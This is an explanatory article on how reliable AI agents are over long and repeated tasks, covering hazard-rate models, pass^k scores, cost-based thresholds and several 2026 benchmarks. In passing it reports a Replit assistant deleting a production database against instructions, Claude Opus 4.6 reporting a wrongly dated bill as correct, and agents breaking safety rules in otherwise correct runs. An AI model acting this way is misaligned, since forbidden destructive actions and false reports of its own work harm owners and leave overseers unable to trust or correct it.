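Hiding past errors from an agent helps in these mental arithmetic tests, where a mistake exists only in the text. A bookkeeping agent's mistake is also saved in the accounts, so the agent needs to know about it to repair it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stopping agents at 319 points where they had just saved a wrong value and letting GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The researchers then checked the next two or three items that still needed a correct value. The new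 agent got 66 percent of these items right when a truthful note named the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51 percent after a note of the same length without useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the earlier agent saving the right value, but left the wrong value in storage, success fell from 50 percent with the original history to 44 percent.

### A half-life for agents

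Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced the number of steps with the time a skilled person would need. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly technical, and estimated how long people take over each. (METR's "time horizon" is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a chosen rate.) Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work, however far it has got. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, this chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success on a task of length t is:

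S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks. This is p^n again, with each minute of human work counted as a step. The model predicts that an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life and 99 percent of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. By the same formula, it succeeds 95 percent of the time on tasks about a fourteenth as long, which is 4.4 minutes for an agent with a one-hour half-life.

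Ord found, without running a formal test, that his curve matched METR's data roughly as well as the curve METR used, although his has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated a 50 percent chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80 percent chance on 15-minute tasks. Ord's formula puts the 80 percent point at 19 minutes. The fit looks worse across all the models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task lengths for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those for 50 percent, whereas a constant failure rate predicts about three times. People didn't fit the curve either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them 0.4 percent success at twelve hours, but they managed more than 20 percent.

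Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is the Weibull curve. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. Every agent had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and the figure for people was about 0.37. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises predicted success on four-hour tasks from 6 to 20 percent. But the prediction gets worse for an owner who wants 95 percent reliability, because the longest task the agent can complete that reliably shrinks from 4.4 minutes to about 47 seconds.

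These figures come from extending a curve beyond the range where the data are good. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but its estimate of the task length for 99 percent success is 20 times longer. He calls such estimates "deeply uncertain".

### Do agents get safer as they go?

A k below 1 seems to show that an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. It could also result from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on the easy half of its tasks and 15 minutes on the hard half. It succeeds on 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks. If all the tasks were alike, a constant failure rate that gave 45 percent at one hour would give only 20 percent at two. The failure rate is constant on every task but appears to fall, because nearly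 all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish these explanations, and used repeated runs as further evidence. If a task's failure rate is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. The chance that both short runs succeed (pass^2) should therefore equal the chance that one run of twice the length succeeds. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If agents became less likely to fail as a run went on, the long run would succeed more often than the two short runs both succeed.

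Zhao found no model in METR's data for which this comparison showed a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, it pointed to a rising one. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If long tasks are harder from the start, the failure rate could appear to rise even if errors don't compound. Testing this would require the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

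### Code and paperwork

Khanal and colleagues varied task length and type of work separately. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks per area in each of four length bands, based on how long they estimated a person would take. They planned 23,760 runs, with ten open-weight models attempting every task three times in each of two harnesses, and collected 23,392.

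In the simpler harness, single runs succeeded on average 76.3 percent of the time on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8 percent on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 50.5 percent on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1 percent on longer ones. The researchers broke the decline down by area using their partial-credit score, where 1 is full marks.

| Area | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
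|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores halved in software and hardly changed in document processing. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because models read much faster than people. A software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25 calls.

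Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than p^n predicts, but their comparison doesn't support this. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of the shortest tasks. The researchers treat tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as the shortest ones, which gives a prediction of 33 percent, above the observed 22.2 percent. By their own definitions, those tasks are at least six times as long, so the prediction should be at most 19 percent, below the observed rate. The stronger models exceed the prediction by much more. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9 percent of the shortest tasks. With a constant failure rate per minute, it would succeed on at most 17 percent of tasks at least 24 times as long, but its actual success rate was 79.8 percent.

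Another of their results suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part in 1 percent of the shortest tasks and 25 percent of the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to errors that lead to more errors, but a steady accumulation of errors would cause failures mostly late in a run, and these runs failed early. The researchers also stopped any run that used 120,000 tokens of input, which may have contributed to the decline.

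They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making progress and acts incoherently. The best models seemed to melt down most, with DeepSeek V3 doing so in 19 percent of its longest tasks. This pattern is probably an artefact of the method, which identified meltdowns by unusual variety in the tools an agent used. With their settings, using four different tools in five consecutive actions could count as a meltdown, and a coding agent does this when it lists the files, reads one, edits it and runs the tests.

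The second harness gave agents a notepad and repeated its contents on every turn. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, it improved no model's score and lowered the scores of six. Kimi K2.5's fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers blame the steps and space the notes used up. Serval's experiment suggests another possibility, that the extra text itself interfered with the work.

The result most favourable to unattended use is in document processing, where DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 93.9 percent of single runs on tasks of more than 30 minutes, compared with 74.7 percent in software engineering. Khanal and colleagues didn't publish pass^3 by task length, so it is unclear whether the 6 percent of runs that failed were on the same few tasks.

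## Is 95 percent the right threshold?

DeepSeek V3's success rate on long document tasks is 93.9 percent, just short of 95 percent. Whether the shortfall matters depends on why the threshold was set at 95, but that number is a rule of thumb that no study appears to have derived.

A blog post by NextFuture is one of the few sources that explicitly state the 95 percent threshold. The post discusses OSV-Bench, a set of 245 tasks in which a model writes specifications based on an operating system. The best model had a pass@1 of 55.1 percent. NextFuture says that real deployment requires a pass@1 above 95 percent, or human review of every output, but offers no calculation for the figure. It also doesn't seem to apply the figure strictly, since it calls coding agents the only category "clearing the bar" based on a score of 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

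Companies that sell or test agents use other thresholds. Amazon, which offers a service for building agents, says automation becomes useful to businesses at 90 percent. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* describes tests in simulated business software that count a task as solved only if all five runs succeed, which it calls "the deployment bar". The two standards can conflict, because an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of runs succeeds five times in a row only 59 percent of the time.

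### What has to reach 95 percent?

The firm with 40 suppliers could hold its agent to 95 percent in at least three ways. It could require that 95 percent of all runs succeed, which allows an average of two bad accounts a month. It could require that 95 percent of suppliers' accounts come out right in every month of the year. Or it could require that each supplier's account have at least a 95 percent chance of coming out right. Two hypothetical agents show how much these standards differ.

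| Agent | Average run succeeds | Suppliers right in all twelve months | Success on the worst supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every supplier | 95% | 54% | 95% |
| Perfect on 38 suppliers, always wrong on two | 95% | 95% | 0% |

A firm that looks only at the average would accept either agent. A firm that wants clean books all year would accept only the agent that always fails the same two suppliers, while one that wants every supplier treated well would accept only the other.

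A 95 percent threshold also gets stricter as k grows, because the agent must succeed on all k runs. Calling an agent "95 percent consistent" therefore means little without the number of runs. If an agent is equally good at every task, a pass^3 of 95 percent requires a success rate of 98.3 percent per run, which is the cube root of 0.95. The same score requires 99.0 percent per run for pass^5 and 99.4 percent for pass^8. Researchers choose k mostly for convenience. Koc and colleagues report pass^3 because they ran each task three times in each configuration, whereas τ-bench made pass^8 familiar.

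### What a check costs and what a failure costs

An owner can work out a threshold instead of borrowing one. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p, a check costs v and catches every failure, and an uncaught failure costs L. Checking costs v on every run. Not checking costs (1 − p) × L on average. Skipping the check pays when (1 − p) × L is less than v, which means:

p > 1 − v/L

The table applies this to a check that costs $5, perhaps ten minutes of a clerk's time.

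| Cost of an uncaught failure | Skipping the check pays above | Failures at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| $100 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| $1,000 | 99.5% | 1 in 200 |
| $10,000 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 |

So 95 percent is the right threshold when a failure costs 20 times as much as a check. For the firm, checking all 40 accounts costs $200 a month. At 95 percent, leaving them unchecked produces two failures at $100 each, which also comes to $200.

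L is often larger than the invoice amount, because the owner is responsible for what the agent does. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs.

The formula also supports setting a minimum success rate for each task rather than an average across tasks, because an owner can decide separately for each supplier whether to check. The p that matters is the success rate on that supplier's account. The agent that is perfect on 38 suppliers and always wrong on two averages 95 percent, and it costs the firm $200 a month whether the firm checks every account or none. If the firm knows which two accounts go wrong, it can check only those, for $10. The minimum should differ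 between tasks because L does, so a $40,000 tax payment needs a higher success rate than a $40 stationery bill.

### What the formula leaves out

Real checks miss some failures. If a reviewer catches only half of them, a $5 check against $100 failures is worth skipping above 90 percent instead of 95. The threshold falls because the check is less effective for the same price, not because the agent is safer. At 90 percent, the firm loses an average of $10 per account with or without the reviewer, and it may be better off finding a better check or not using the agent. Caught failures also cost money, because somebody has to redo the work. If that costs $40, even a perfect check is worth skipping above about 92 percent.

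Using an average for L causes a more serious problem. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $10 each and the other one costs $100,000. The average is about $1,010, which puts the threshold for a $5 check at 99.5 percent. An owner who has seen only the ordinary failures would put L at $10 and the threshold at 50 percent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. Their examples of serious failures include an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Some losses can't sensibly go into an average at all, such as one that would bankrupt the firm, because the firm would not survive to benefit from the money it saved on checks.

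Failures may also happen together. If a new version of the model misreads a date format, all 40 accounts could go wrong in the same month. The average number of failures over several years might be no higher than before, but a firm that can handle two bad accounts a month may be unable to handle 40 at once. The Princeton researchers warn that this gets worse when agents use each other's outputs, because one agent then builds on another's mistake. A failure that affects every account is at least easy to find, since checking any one of them would reveal it.

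Volume isn't in the formula, but it affects both the harm from failures and the cost of checking. A 95 percent success rate means two bad accounts out of 40 but 50,000 bad conversations out of a million, and a regulator or a newspaper may care about the total. Volume also makes automated checks cheaper per task. A check that costs $10,000 to build costs 10 cents a task over 100,000 tasks. If each failure costs $100, the success rate needed to justify skipping the check rises from 95 to 99.9 percent. A large company may therefore have good reason to keep checking an agent that a small firm could reasonably run unchecked.

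### The case for three to five nines

Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 99.9 percent is three nines and 99.999 percent is five. In *New Paper*, a post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call for three to five nines when an agent works autonomously in a high-stakes setting. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. In March 2026, they and two Princeton colleagues told the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that no current agent came close.

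The firm does 480 reconciliations a year. At 95 percent reliability, 24 of them go wrong. At 99.9 percent, one goes wrong about every two years, and at 99.999 percent, one goes wrong roughly every two centuries. By the cost formula, 99.9 to 99.999 percent suits tasks where a failure costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a check, or $5,000 to $500,000 if a check costs $5. That range is plausible for a hospital's drug orders or a bank's large transfers, but far too high for most office work.

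The researchers didn't derive their figures from costs, however. They distinguish how often an agent fails from how it fails, and they were answering the objection that an agent with 99 percent accuracy might be good enough even if its errors were completely unpredictable. They estimated that in high-stakes work, how an agent fails would stop mattering at three to five nines (99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy). An agent like B, whose owner can predict its failures, might be acceptable at a lower accuracy.

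Their doubt about progress rests on a second argument, that each tenfold cut in failures should be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would then take as much work as going from 90 to 99. If so, it is misleading to draw a straight line through past scores, which on their measures would reach 100 percent in three years. But progress could still be fast. Going from 90 to 99.999 percent takes four such steps, and the argument is consistent with each taking six months or ten years. The researchers say that they expect this pattern but could be wrong.

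*George Adams's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, also argues that fully automating research and engineering requires nines of reliability. Adams compares agents to self-driving cars, where engineers have mostly solved each component but the combined system still isn't robust. He proposes that METR measure the length of task agents can complete 99.9 percent of the time, alongside its existing figures for 50 and 80 percent. His reasoning is the same as the p^n argument, and it doesn't account for errors that agents repair.

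### The case for accepting less

Many developers think the threshold shouldn't apply to the success rate of the model alone. After Microsoft's researchers found that models' work degraded over long delegated tasks, the company cautioned in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* against concluding that such systems lack practical value. It pointed out that many deployed systems surround the model with verification procedures and human oversight. Microsoft sells such systems, so it has an interest in this view, but the reasoning is sound. An agent that fails one time in ten is useful if an inexpensive program catches every failure and sends it to a clerk, who then handles a tenth of the work.

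Using easy checks is therefore compatible with setting a high threshold. An easy check makes a mediocre agent worth using, and it is worth keeping for the same reason when the agent improves. An 80 percent success rate may be acceptable with such a check but unacceptable without it.

Reversible actions, by contrast, reduce L. If the firm can restore a supplier's account from yesterday's copy, an error that would have cost $100 might cost $20, and the threshold with a $5 check falls from 95 to 75 percent. Although the Princeton researchers insist on nines of reliability, they agree that rollback and undo mechanisms are especially important when nobody reviews an agent's work.

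But an undo button helps only if somebody notices the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the bill with the wrong date was correct, so its owner would have had no reason to restore anything. Many of agents' actions also have effects outside the software. The firm can delete an entry in its own books, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read, and recovering a payment from the wrong supplier may take months.

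The two sides disagree less than it appears from their numbers. The Princeton researchers say that a chatbot handling financial transactions needs higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant, which is close to what advocates of lower thresholds want. They disagree mostly about how often an owner can discover a failure before it does harm.

### Aircraft and safety systems

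The call for nines borrows from industries where failures kill people. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target used by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, and give the limit for its strictest level, SIL 4, as a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. (That figure is a simplification, as the standard has separate targets for systems that act only in emergencies and for those that run continuously.)

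An agent with a 99.999 percent success rate on one-hour tasks would fail once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times as often as the aviation target allows. But the aviation target covers only catastrophes, and most aircraft faults just delay a flight or inconvenience the crew. An agent's success rate usually counts every fault, down to the missing file names in ShellBench's restaurant task. A fairer comparison would use the rate at which agents cause serious harm, which no success score measures.

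Aviation engineers can also protect against a part's failure by installing a second one. If two independent sensors each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. An agent's owner can't get the same protection by running two copies of one model, because their failures aren't independent. Devstral-2 failed nearly a quarter of its coding tasks in all five attempts, so a second copy would probably have failed most of them too. Aviation standards also require flight software to behave deterministically and pass extensive tests against a specification, but nobody can list in advance every request that a customer might type to an agent.

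The practice of setting the target according to the harm does carry over. IEC 61508 ties the permitted probability of failure to the consequences of failing, so a system that prevents an explosion has to meet a stricter target than one that prevents a spill. The cost formula also sets the target according to the harm, which it measures in dollars.

### How reliable are people?

The alternative to an unattended agent is often a person, who also makes mistakes. Meta's personal agent, Muse, telephones US businesses to book appointments and get quotes. Meta has tested a "human concierge" for it, in which a contractor can make a call that Muse can't complete. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, citing internal Meta posts seen by Reuters, that human callers succeeded 95 to 98 percent of the time in tests and that the AI alone succeeded less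 often.

These callers would pass a 95 percent threshold and fail a 99.9 percent one, yet businesses have always relied on people like them to make calls. Part of their advantage over AI was unrelated to skill, since one insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised that an AI was calling. Success rates also leave out some of the harm that people do. For example, an employee reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call.

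Comparing an agent with a person gives another threshold. Suppose a person succeeds with probability q and the agent saves s dollars per task. The agent is the better choice when its extra failures cost less than it saves, which means:

p > q − s/L

If a person succeeds 97 percent of the time and the agent saves $20, the agent needs a success rate of 77 percent when a failure costs $100, 95 percent when it costs $1,000 and 96.8 percent when it costs $10,000. This threshold never rises above the person's success rate, however much a failure costs. Someone who demands 99.9 percent from an agent in a job where people manage 97 is asking it to do better than the people it would replace. That can be reasonable, but it needs a justification, such as the risk that an agent may repeat one error across thousands of customers.

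An owner has to know q to use this formula, and researchers disagree about how to measure it even for tasks on which they have timed people. The skilled people in METR's tests are known as baseliners. If their Weibull curve held for very short tasks, they would reach 95 percent only on tasks of about five seconds. Programmers clearly don't need supervision after five seconds, so either the curve is wrong for very short tasks or the baseliners' results are a poor guide to what professionals can do.

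*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on LessWrong, proposed replacing METR's fixed success rates with the longest task on which an agent is more reliable than people. This is the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the baseliners' curve, so the result depends heavily on the baseliners. For GPT-5, the curves crossed at 4.5 hours, past the 2.3 hours at which its success rate fell to half, because the baseliners were also failing most of the longer tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

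That number is an artefact of two nearly parallel curves, because a slight change in the slope of either one can move their crossing point almost anywhere. The author estimated that the baseliners succeeded on about 22 percent of the longest tasks. If well-motivated people would have done about twice as well, Claude's crossing point falls to 35.9 minutes. The author says METR itself plays down these baselines because the participants had too little incentive to succeed. One commenter took the 444 billion minutes as a claim that Claude had become a superhuman programmer, and asked for evidence. The author replied that Claude had only caught up with METR's existing baselines, and that better ones were therefore needed.

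The author also objects to requiring the same success rate from agents at every task length. The baseliners' curve, extended to month-long tasks, gives about 3 percent, so it is unclear why an agent should need 50 or 80 percent to count as human-level. But the author notes that METR's longer tasks may also be harder, so a month-long task on the same curve could be like proving a difficult theorem. A month of bookkeeping is long but not that hard, and a competent, motivated clerk will get nearly all of it right. The firm would learn more about q from its auditor's corrections to last year's books than from METR's baseliners.

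## How consistent are the best agents in late 2026?

ShellBench, the set of everyday tasks that includes the restaurant problem, provides some of the most recent evidence on whether any agent meets an owner's threshold over repeated runs. Between 7 and 20 November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses on its 100 tasks. Each model had three attempts at each task at each of three effort levels, which control how much it reasons before acting. The researchers left out one pairing of model and harness because it wouldn't run without modifications, so there were 53,100 runs in total.

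### A hundred everyday errands

The tasks are based on more than 10 million requests that people made to personal AI assistants and agreed to share for research. Koc and colleagues sorted the requests into groups, used a model to describe a typical scenario for each group, and had developers build realistic files and applications for each scenario. The requests have a median length of 43 words, but the agent typically has 188 files to search. Some files are out of date or contradict each other, and a few are phishing emails. The median run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness, so the tasks are short compared with a month's bookkeeping.

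Programs grade ten of the tasks. The other 90 have checklists, which together contain 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety. A run fails if the agent misses a single criterion of either kind. In one task, the agent has to choose a time for a clinic appointment. It can use a private calendar entry to help it choose, but it fails if its reply discloses that entry.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did best, passing 62.5 percent of single runs. Koc and colleagues scored three runs in each of its 1,500 settings, where a setting is one task in one harness at one effort level. All three runs succeeded in 48.8 percent of settings (pass^3), and at least one succeeded in 75.1 percent (pass@3). Astra therefore succeeded in some runs but not others in about 26 percent of settings. In the roughly 25 percent where every run failed, an owner who could spot every bad run and try again twice would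 still have had no good result.

In the mixed settings, Astra succeeded about half the time. The three scores imply that it succeeded twice in 14.8 percent of all settings and once in 11.5 percent. Suppose an owner has Astra do a task twice as a trial and lets it run unattended only if both runs succeed. The third run then succeeds about 91 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent without a trial. By the cost formula, leaving such tasks unchecked is worthwhile when a failure costs less than about 11 times as much as a check. The estimate assumes that the real job repeats the trial exactly, as ShellBench's runs did. A real job, such as processing next month's invoices, will differ from the trial, so the benefit is probably smaller.

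The table shows nine of the 12 models, averaged over harnesses and effort levels. The fourth column, pass^3 divided by pass@1, gives the chance that after one successful run, the next two also succeed.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Next two also succeed | Runs that fail a safety criterion | Estimated cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
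| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% | 14.4% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% | 16.2% | $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% | 16.8% | $0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% | 24.4% | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% | 20.6% | $0.01 |

The top three models are within 1.1 percentage points of each other on single runs. That is too close to rank them, because one model's score in the same harness typically varied by about 2 points between attempts. The gap in pass^3 is 3 points. Astra costs nearly six times as much per run as Sol for these small gains.

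The weaker models are also less consistent on the tasks they can do. After one success, Astra succeeds in both of the next two runs 78 percent of the time, compared with only 36 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models with similar average scores can also differ in consistency. Muse Wonder Full passes slightly more single runs than Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus passes all three runs more often.

Strict grading explains part of the shortfall from 95 percent. When Koc and colleagues rescored the runs without the criteria that required agents to name their sources or deal with outdated information, Astra's pass@1 rose to 74.7 percent. Task selection may explain some of the rest. Before the final human review, the tasks went through an automated screen for difficulty and fairness, which included trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the easiest tasks may be missing. ShellBench's scores therefore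 don't estimate how many of a typical person's requests an agent would get right.

### Model, harness and effort

In a comparison of the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation in pass@1 and the choice of harness for 0.36 percent. The rest came from particular pairings and from chance. The average scores of the harnesses ranged only from 42.9 percent for Claude Code to 45.2 percent for OpenClaw. (Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, but its lead over the next harness, Pi, was a hundredth of a point.)

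These figures understate how much the harness matters to someone choosing among good models, because the 11 models include some very weak ones, which inflates the share of variation due to the model. Among the five best models, the choice of model accounts for 65.6 percent of the variation and the harness for 16.5 percent.

The harness can matter even more for consistency. Astra's pass^3 was 54.7 percent in Codex, the highest of any pairing, but 37.7 percent in Claude Code. That 17-point gap is far larger than the gap between Astra and its closest rivals. The best harness also differed by model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Hermes, at 53.0 percent, and lowest in Codex, at 44.0 percent. An owner therefore has to test the model and harness together.

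Koc and colleagues can't tell which part of a harness causes such differences, because each harness has its own prompt, tools and software. Some models worked badly with particular harnesses. Muse Wonder Full left no files in 18.9 percent of its runs in Claude Code, and its pass^3 there was 13.7 percent, compared with 35.7 percent in Pi. Missing files were rare for Astra in Claude Code, but all three OpenAI models made 144 to 184 percent more tool calls in that harness than their own averages.

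Raising the reasoning effort setting helped the leading models only a little. Astra's pass@1 rose from 60.1 percent at the lowest setting to 64.3 percent at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained much more, rising from 29.8 to 48.9 percent, while Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1 points. This suggests that too little thinking is not the main reason the best models fail, since the highest setting did not bring them much closer to 95 percent.

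### Correct answers that break a rule

Across all the models, 15.7 percent of runs failed at least one safety criterion. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9 percent) still failed on safety, and an owner who checked only whether the answer was right would have accepted them.

Astra had the lowest rate, breaking safety criteria in 6.5 percent of its otherwise correct runs. At that rate, it would have passed about 93.5 percent of runs even if it had got every answer right. The harm in these cases varies, and some of the criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. Koc and colleagues didn't measure how much damage each broken rule would do, so the overall rate is best read as a measure of how often agents broke the rules.

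### An unattended Mac

Some people keep a small Mac running around the clock for an agent to use. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for this use with 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. A typical task is to create a calendar and add three events to it. The 676 tasks come from 169 originals, each expanded into four variants that differ in wording and in details such as names and dates. Every run starts on a fresh virtual Mac and may take up to 50 steps. At the end, a script checks the machine's files, applications and settings, so no language model has to judge the result.

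The best combination tested was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, which solved 73.7 percent of tasks in single runs. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*, it solved 85.2 percent in at least one of four runs and 58.6 percent in all four. It therefore solved about 27 percent of tasks in some runs but not others, and never solved 15 percent. The share with mixed results was also roughly a quarter for Astra on ShellBench, although Opus 4.6 is an older model and was tested on different tasks with mechanical grading.

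Much of OpenClaw's success came from its skills, which are ready-made instructions for common chores such as managing reminders. On tasks with a matching skill, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for a plain agent that used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On tasks without a matching skill, most models did worse in OpenClaw than as plain agents. For the firm, this suggests that a written procedure for each kind of invoice could help considerably, and that an agent's record on routine bills does not reliably predict how it will handle a new kind.

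Over all the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 39.2 percent of runs as a plain agent, and GPT-5.4 in 58.4 percent. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a score of 69.2 percent for a new model trained specifically to operate computers, with the same kind of controls. The model's developers ran this test themselves, on 30 physical Mac minis instead of virtual machines. Scores ranged from 81.0 percent on multimedia tasks to 58.6 percent on tasks that span several applications. The official grader gave no credit for any of the 12 clock tasks, which by itself lowers the maximum score to about 98 percent. The result shows that plain agents have improved since June, but a single-run score provides little evidence about consistency.

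### Banking, consulting and law

Scores for professional work start much lower. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. They include reviewing contracts and valuing companies in spreadsheets, and are divided among 33 simulated workplaces with shared files. In January 2026, the best agent used Gemini 3 Flash and passed 24.0 percent of single runs, followed by one using GPT-5.2 with 23.0 percent. The benchmark also has a pass^8 score, which counts only tasks an agent passes in all eight runs. This can't be higher than the single-run score, so the best agent's pass^8 in January was at most 24 percent.

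Those models are now several generations old, and their scores are hard to compare with newer ones. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which compares types of tools for office agents, used a version of APEX-Agents from early June. In July the benchmark's makers added connections to two sources of financial data. They also run each model at its maximum reasoning effort for their public leaderboard, while the paper used each provider's default. Two scores for the same model on the same 480 tasks can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to its reliability.

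In a newer test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six current models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that led ShellBench. The test measured quality, not consistency, and a model could fall short in the same way every time. But an agent whose usual work isn't good enough would need a reviewer however consistent it was.

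### Easy questions, answered every time

Agents may fail at professional work because it is hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

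The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. For the main score, family pass^4, a model has to answer all four questions correctly in repeated attempts. A model that counts the mugs correctly in one picture but miscounts them in a similar one fails the family.

The top five of the 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right and solved every family at least once in four attempts. But their family pass^4, the share of families they got right in all four attempts, averaged only 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. It made at least one mistake in nearly 8 percent of families. Faisal describes this as failing nearly 8 percent of the time, but only 2 to 4 percent of its individual answers were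 wrong.

The best models get more than 95 percent of easy answers right on average, which meets one version of the 95 percent standard. No model meets the version that requires getting at least 95 percent of the families right every time.

The questions are a biased sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for mistakes that would seem absurd from an advanced model. The same models would make fewer errors on ordinary simple questions.

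Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, although only 58 percent of the questions include an image. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the most common were misjudging position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Visual errors matter more for agents that operate a computer through screenshots or read scanned bills than for those that receive their data as text.

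Kelly and colleagues left out tools and harnesses so that the scores would reflect the model alone. An agent with tools might do better, for instance by enlarging part of an image before answering. It might also do worse, because a job can contain dozens of such small judgements and one mistake can spoil the rest.

### Where agents pass 95 percent

Benchmark designers tend to remove tasks on which agents almost never fail. Kelly and colleagues removed questions that their panel of models always answered correctly, and Koc and colleagues used an automated review to screen tasks for difficulty. A question that every model gets right doesn't help compare models, but it may be the kind of work that an owner could hand over to an agent. The shortage of published scores above 95 percent is therefore weaker evidence that agents are unreliable than it appears.

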